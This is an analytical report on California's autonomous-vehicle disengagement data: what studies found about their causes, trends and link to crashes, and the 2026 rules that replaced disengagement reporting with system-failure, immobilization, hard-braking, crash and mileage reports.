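Statewide, the share of disengagements attributed to planning fell from 29% in 2022 to 8% in 2023, while the share attributed to prediction rose from 19% to 31%. At Apple, planning fell from 32% to 8% and prediction rose from 25% to 60%. Apple's software may have changed, but the shift could also reflect a change in how disengagements were described, because Khan and colleagues noticed that companies had altered the prompts their drivers used to describe them.

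Zhang and colleagues traced 5,493 of 7,761 driver takeovers, or 71%, to a problem in the system. This suggests that faulty systems explain the high share of driver takeovers better than discomfort and insufficient trust, the reasons the researchers gave. Drivers initiated 97% of the disengagements coded as control errors, compared with 65% of those coded as planning errors. One plausible reason is that software can easily detect when a planner returns no path, but its checks may miss a car braking too hard.

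### Did drivers take over less as the cars gained experience?

Studies appear to disagree on how automatic disengagements change with testing experience. Sinha and colleagues report that Boggs and colleagues found the probability that the system initiated a disengagement rose by 0.014 with each further month of testing. But Ward cites another 2021 study by Sinha's group, on data up to 2019, in which automatic disengagements fell with experience while driver takeovers remained frequent.

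Much of the conflict may come from the studies measuring different things. Boggs and colleagues modeled who initiated a disengagement, given that one had happened. If a fleet went from 10 automatic disengagements and 90 driver takeovers per 100,000 miles to 8 and 32, both kinds would become rarer, but the automatic share would double from 10% to 20%. The mix of companies also differs. Boggs and colleagues dropped the repetitive records of Apple and Uber, while the dataset that Sinha and colleagues published includes both companies. The study periods differ by only a year, so they are a less likely explanation.

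Even within one company, the split can swing too widely to show a trend. Skokan and Mareček (2025), in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?*, compiled Waymo's figures:

| Year | Driver | System | Driver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 111 | 11 | 91% |
| 2019 | 90 | 13 | 87% |
| 2020 | 17 | 6 | 74% |
| 2021 | 141 | 151 | 48% |
| 2022 | 158 | 6 | 96% |

The share of disengagements initiated by the driver shrank steadily through 2021, then reached its highest level in 2022. Gradual learning can hardly explain the drop from 151 automatic disengagements to 6. A changed threshold for handing back control, or the repair of one recurring fault, seems more likely.

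### Estimating whether a fleet's rate is falling

An annual rate hides any change within the year. From December 2017 companies had to give the exact date of each disengagement, which let Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, estimate a rate that varies from day to day. Their model is:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance car i drives on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the fleet's event rate that day, in disengagements per thousand miles. Their product, λᵢ(t), is the car's expected number of disengagements that day. At an event rate of 0.1, a car driving 50 miles a day would have 0.005 expected disengagements per day, or one every 200 days.

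Hong and colleagues then looked for the curve λ₀(t) that made the reported disengagement dates most probable, given the miles driven. A falling curve means disengagements became rarer per mile. They tried three standard curves from software engineering and a more flexible one that could bend several times. They had to assume each car drove the same distance every day within a month, because companies reported only monthly mileage.

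The results cover December 2017 to November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Average per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 | about 0.1, then 0.05 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 | about 0.2, then 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 | about 10, then 0.1 |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 | about 0.6 throughout |

A rate of 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles equals 20,000 miles per disengagement, so by late 2019 both Waymo and Cruise were doing considerably better than their averages for that year. Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is much less certain because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

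Hong and colleagues also used the model to check whether some cars in a fleet disengaged more often than others after accounting for mileage. They found no sign of this, which makes sense if all the cars ran the same software.

Some researchers treated a falling disengagement rate as a sign of better technology. However, they had no data on speed, type of road or vehicle model, so they could not rule out that the decline came from easier routes or a narrower rule for counting disengagements. Easier routes are a less likely explanation for Cruise, which tested in San Francisco.

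### Whether the reports showed readiness

Skokan and Mareček asked whether the reports could show that the technology was ready. They combined 12 companies' reports from 2015 to 2022, covering 100,018 disengagements over about 9.4 million miles. The distance per disengagement rose by roughly 680 miles a year. They concluded that the reports were useful for showing the direction of change but could not by themselves establish that a system was reliable or mature.

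That conclusion is sensible, but their statistics do little to support it. Apple accounts for 83% of the disengagements, so a change in how Apple counts them can change the total. The sample also leaves out Cruise and Zoox. Some of the trend lines are fitted to very few points. One fits perfectly only because they used a sixth-degree curve for seven annual values, and a curve of that degree can pass through any seven annual values.

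In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) criticized researchers' reliance on the California data. They objected to inconsistent reporting and an ambiguous definition of disengagement, and pointed out that outsiders cannot trace a fault in proprietary software. Their team at the Technical University of Munich instead tested a converted Volkswagen van running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and kept the logs.

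The van drove 236 kilometers (147 miles) over 26 trips in September 2025 and had 30 disengagements, about one every five miles. An expert reviewed the recordings, identified the cause of each disengagement and rated its severity. Perception errors caused 12, planning errors 8, hardware faults 3 and a localization error 1. In the other six, the safety driver took over although the van was driving safely and legally.

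In the test, the van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement, but the other four accounted for 13% of all its disengagements.

In the Munich team's test, six of 30 takeovers were unnecessary, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 39%. That share can't be applied to California's fleets, because the team tested a prototype on one fixed route and defined disengagement more broadly. But the team could use its logs to distinguish an overcautious driver from a failing system, which readers of the DMV's one-line descriptions usually could not do.

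### Did disengagements predict crashes?

Google's simulator gave the most direct evidence that some takeovers prevented crashes. According to Dixit and colleagues, Google calculated that 13 of the 69 driver takeovers in its first report would otherwise have ended in a collision, or about one per 33,000 miles. Google's cars had nine actual accidents over the same period, none of which Dixit and colleagues considered the car's fault. The simulator's results suggest that most of the takeovers Google reported did not prevent a crash, though this depends on the simulator being accurate.

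Dixit and colleagues also compared accidents with miles driven. The monthly figures had a correlation of 0.73, but nine of the ten accidents involved Google. For Google alone, the correlation fell to 0.49 and was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Cumulative totals had a correlation of 0.98, but a high figure is expected because both totals can only rise. These results show only that cars that drive more have more accidents. They do not test whether the disengagement rate adds any information.

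The ratio of accidents to disengagements varies widely. Favarò and colleagues found one accident per 178 disengagements, according to Ward. Boggs and colleagues started from totals of 124 crashes and 159,840 disengagements, or one crash per 1,289 disengagements. Google's first report gives one per 38, while Mercedes-Benz had at least 487 disengagements in the same period and no accidents. Differences this large probably reflect how companies counted disengagements more than how dangerous the disengagements were.

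Khattak, Fontaine and Smith came closer with a model, apparently the one Sinha and colleagues summarize, that distinguished between no disengagement, a disengagement without a crash, and a disengagement with a crash. They found that problems with the system and the behavior of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. This helps explain individual events but does not show that a fleet with a worse disengagement rate crashes more.

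None of these studies establishes that disengagement rates predict crashes once miles driven are accounted for. A suitable test could use a model such as:

expected crashes = miles × a × (disengagements per mile)ᵇ

Here a and b are constants to estimate from many companies' records. If b were reliably above zero, companies with higher disengagement rates would tend to have more crashes per mile.

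The California data make it difficult to test whether disengagements predict crashes. In the 259 crash reports that Sinha and colleagues assembled, the autonomous vehicle was at fault in only 12%, or about 31 crashes across all companies. Only 54% of the 259 crashes happened in autonomous mode, and the disengagement reports do not include the miles driven manually. When a test driver takes over in time, the takeover counts as a disengagement and may prevent a crash, so a company with a poor system and alert drivers could have many disengagements and few crashes. In August 2024, Khan and colleagues still listed matching disengagements to crash data as their next step.

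The data can support a finding that Cruise's reported disengagement rate fell between 2017 and 2019, or that its engineers blamed planning more often than perception. But a lower reported rate than Zoox's does not show that Cruise's cars were safer.

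## Why California abolished the reports in 2026 and what replaced them

The DMV's August 2024 draft rules would have increased disengagement reporting to once a month and extended it to deployed vehicles. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which manages the city's streets and transit, welcomed the change. In December 2025 the DMV instead proposed to drop the reports.

### From more reporting to none

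The legislature had also tried to widen reporting with a 2024 bill, AB 3061. According to CalMatters' *AB 3061* (2024), it would have required companies to report crashes and disengagements from July 31, 2025, in deployment as well as testing, and to file quarterly figures for miles, immobilizations and certain traffic violations. From 2028 the DMV would have had to publish the reports in machine-readable form within 90 days of receiving them. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 and the Assembly 65–4, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 27, 2024.

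The California DMV formally proposed its new rules on April 25, 2025. That version still had a section on disengagement reports and would have required companies applying for a deployment permit to submit disengagement data with the application. The DMV took written comments until June 9 and held a hearing in San Francisco the next day. It explained in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that commenters had asked it to collect reports of system failures instead, and that it agreed.

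On December 3, 2025, the California DMV announced a revised text that removed the disengagement reports in *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles* (2025). A second revision in January 2026 did not restore them. The final rules followed on April 28, 2026, and the DMV described their reporting requirements as a modernization in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The disengagement reports published in February 2026 were the last, because the DMV repealed the requirement before the next reports were due on January 1, 2027.

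### The DMV's reasons

In its Final Statement of Reasons, the California DMV wrote that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of how safely an automated system performs, and that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

The argument came from the industry, which the DMV described as collectively opposed to expanding the reports. Companies pointed out that the automated system stops driving in disengagements, immobilizations and system failures alike. They argued that disengagements had the weakest connection to safety of the three, because test drivers often switch the system off for routine or discretionary reasons. The DMV accepted this, and also wanted to spare companies the work of reporting deactivations unrelated to safety.

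This reasoning depends on a misstatement of the old rule, which left out routine deactivations, although precautionary ones were a gray area. The California DMV wrote that it had "required reporting any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". When the DMV released the last reports in February 2026, it told the public that a disengagement meant a driver taking control because of "a technology failure or other concern", which is looser than the rule but much narrower than "any deactivation".

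The claim better describes what some companies submitted, such as Apple before it changed its counting rule. But the DMV could have dealt with this over-reporting by spelling out when safety requires a takeover, so the over-reporting is only a weak reason to stop collecting the data.

A better reason for abolishing the reports was Koopman's worry that they discouraged test drivers from taking over. The industry's request for the new rules is therefore not enough reason to dismiss them. It matters more whether the replacements record the dangerous events that the old reports recorded.

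### The replacements

The table shows how often companies must file each of the five main reports under the adopted rules in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | – | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Vehicle immobilizations | – | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
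| Autonomous miles | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | – |
| Crashes | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |

The rules took effect on April 28, 2026, according to *USA*, a notice from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. The crash reporting requirement applied immediately. Companies had 120 days, until August 26, to prepare for the other testing reports. Most monthly reports are due around the middle of the following month, and braking reports are due by the 30th. The first quarterly reports for deployed vehicles covered July to September and were due on September 30.

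This timetable appears to leave a gap in the testing record. The last disengagement reports cover testing through November 30, 2025, and the monthly mileage requirement starts almost nine months later. In between, companies had no regular report to file on their test miles or takeovers. The DMV may recover some of the data, because a company that wants to expand its driverless testing must submit data on its system failures, crashes and hard braking from the year before it applies.

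### System failures, and three takeovers

The system failure report is the closest replacement for the disengagement report. Its definition relies on the "dynamic driving task", which is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. A system failure is a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of that work "on a sustained basis". The definition also includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", which an earlier version in the California DMV's draft deployment rules did not mention.

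In testing, a company must report every instance in which a test driver takes over in response to such a failure. The report gives the date, the time, the coordinates to within about 11 meters and a plain-language description of the cause. The company still has to decide whether the system failed, but if it accepts that it did, it must report the takeover whatever a simulation predicts would have happened otherwise. This closes one of the old loopholes, which let companies use simulator replays to excuse takeovers.

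Three invented events show what has changed:

- **Sensor fault:** A laser sensor stops working on a city street. The system sounds an alert and the test driver takes over.
- **Precautionary takeover:** A child is standing close to the curb, and the driver takes over in case the child steps out. A replay later shows that the car was already slowing and would have stopped in time.
- **Bad maneuver:** All the equipment is working, but the system misjudges the speed of an oncoming car and starts to turn left across its path. The driver brakes just in time.

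| Event | Reported under the old rule? | Reported under the new rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Yes | Yes, if the fault makes the system's driving unreliable or degrades it |
| Precautionary takeover | Depended on how the company read "required" | No |
| Bad maneuver | Yes | Unclear, because it depends on what counts as a malfunction |

A company could argue that the left turn was not a system failure because nothing broke, the software ran as built, and one misjudgment does not stop a system from driving on a sustained basis. The California DMV explained that a takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a system failure, which gives this argument some support.

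There is also a good case for reporting it. A system that turns into the path of an oncoming car is not driving reliably, even if its hardware is working. The DMV's categories for the underlying cause include weather, construction and the actions of other road users, none of which is a malfunction, so the DMV seems to expect some reports in which every component worked. It also described a system failure as a "malfunction or degradation", which is broader than a broken part.

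The second reading fits the DMV's stated aim of capturing safety-critical events, but the company is the first to decide which reading applies. It has a reason to prefer the narrow one, because its system failures go to the DMV when it applies for wider driverless testing. The DMV can ask for sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a reported failure, demand information about other incidents, and suspend a deployment permit if a company submits misleading information. These powers are useful once the DMV has heard about an event, but when a test driver prevents a crash, people outside the car may never know anything went wrong.

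If companies treat poor planning by working software as normal operation, the new reports will omit the largest category of disengagements in the study by Boggs and colleagues. The other reports would not reliably capture these cases. The braking report covers braking by the automated system, not by the test driver, and the crash report applies only if the driver acts too late to prevent a crash. The DMV's definition, which was meant to exclude trivial takeovers, may also exclude some of the most serious ones.

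### Driverless cars that get stuck

For driverless test cars, companies report vehicle immobilizations instead. An immobilization happens when a car stops in an "active travel lane" and cannot continue driving itself, and someone has to retrieve it, drive it on the scene, or drive it remotely.

The report is much more detailed than the old disengagement form. Companies must state how many minutes the car was stopped, what they tried before a human stepped in and how the car left the lane. They must also say whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, fire station or police station, interfered with an active emergency or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck within 50 meters of each other. This should help cities, which have to deal with the blocked streets.

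The definition of an immobilization has no minimum duration and depends on how the stop ends. A company must report a two-minute lane blockage if a remote driver steers the car away, but not a 20-minute blockage if the car drives off by itself. The rule is less clear when a remote assistant, who can advise the car but not drive it, gets it moving again. The definition seems to exclude that case, yet the California DMV lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a stop can end.

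The SFMTA objected to the words "active travel lane", but the DMV kept them without defining them. A company might argue that a car stranded in a bus stop or a parking lane was not in an active travel lane, even if it kept buses from reaching the curb. A driverless car that detects a serious fault and pulls safely out of traffic also does not count as immobilized. Engineers want cars to do this, but it means the count of immobilizations will not show how often driverless systems fail. The old rule could cover such a stop because it did not depend on where the car ended up.

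### Hard braking

Hard braking has a numerical definition, which leaves companies less room for interpretation. A company must report braking by the automated system if it meets all of these conditions:

- The car loses at least 3 meters per second of speed, or about 7 mph.
- It slows at more than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second.
- The road has a speed limit of 35 mph or higher.

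Suppose a test car on a road with a 40 mph limit brakes at 6 meters per second squared for 0.6 seconds. It slows by 3.6 meters per second, or about 8 mph, and the company must report it. If the car instead brakes at 4.5 meters per second squared for three seconds, it slows by 13.5 meters per second, or about 30 mph, but the company does not have to report it because the braking never passed the threshold of 5 meters per second squared. The company would not have to report either event on a street with a 30 mph limit.

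The SFMTA objected to the 35 mph threshold. The California DMV argued that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and that counting harmless or even commendable braking would mislead the public. The speed argument makes sense for rear-end crashes, but most San Francisco streets have lower limits, and cars most often meet pedestrians and cyclists on those streets. The same rules keep driverless heavy trucks off most local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, because the DMV considers places such as school zones and residential neighborhoods complex. It is odd to treat slow streets as especially demanding for trucks but collect no braking data there.

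Even on fast roads, a high count is hard to interpret. A car may brake hard because it detected a hazard late, or because it responded well to someone else's reckless behavior. Companies must report what kind of object the system identified as the reason for braking, how far away it was and how quickly the gap was closing. These details should help distinguish the cases, and an entry with no recognized object would suggest that the car had braked for nothing. The DMV had also planned to make permit applicants explain the cause of each event, but it dropped that requirement because of the manual work involved.

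### Crashes, violations and miles

Companies must now send the DMV the full reports they file with the federal regulator, NHTSA, for crashes in California involving test or deployed vehicles. If NHTSA withdraws its reporting order, companies must keep following the June 2025 version in California, so the state will still get the data.

The DMV also gets a record of alleged traffic violations. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" when they see a car break a traffic law in autonomous mode. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car seemed dangerous. Unlike system failure reports, these notices come from outside the company.

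The mileage reports may be the biggest improvement. Companies with a deployment permit must report each vehicle's autonomous miles every quarter, with some exceptions for privately owned cars. The DMV can combine those miles with the crash and immobilization reports to calculate rates for commercial robotaxi services, which the disengagement reports never covered. If the rates look bad, the DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, hours or operating area without suspending its permit.

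The same data would also make it possible to rank companies by miles per system failure. That ranking would have many of the old one's weaknesses. Companies would still decide which events to count, and a month of testing would often produce only a handful of them. The coordinates would show where each failure happened, but the mileage reports do not separate freeway miles from city miles, so nobody could calculate a failure rate for each kind of road.

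Outsiders need the data to calculate any of these rates. DMV Director Steve Gordon said the rules would improve transparency, according to the California DMV. But unlike the vetoed bill, the new reporting sections set no deadline for publishing the data. Companies can also ask the DMV to withhold information as a trade secret.
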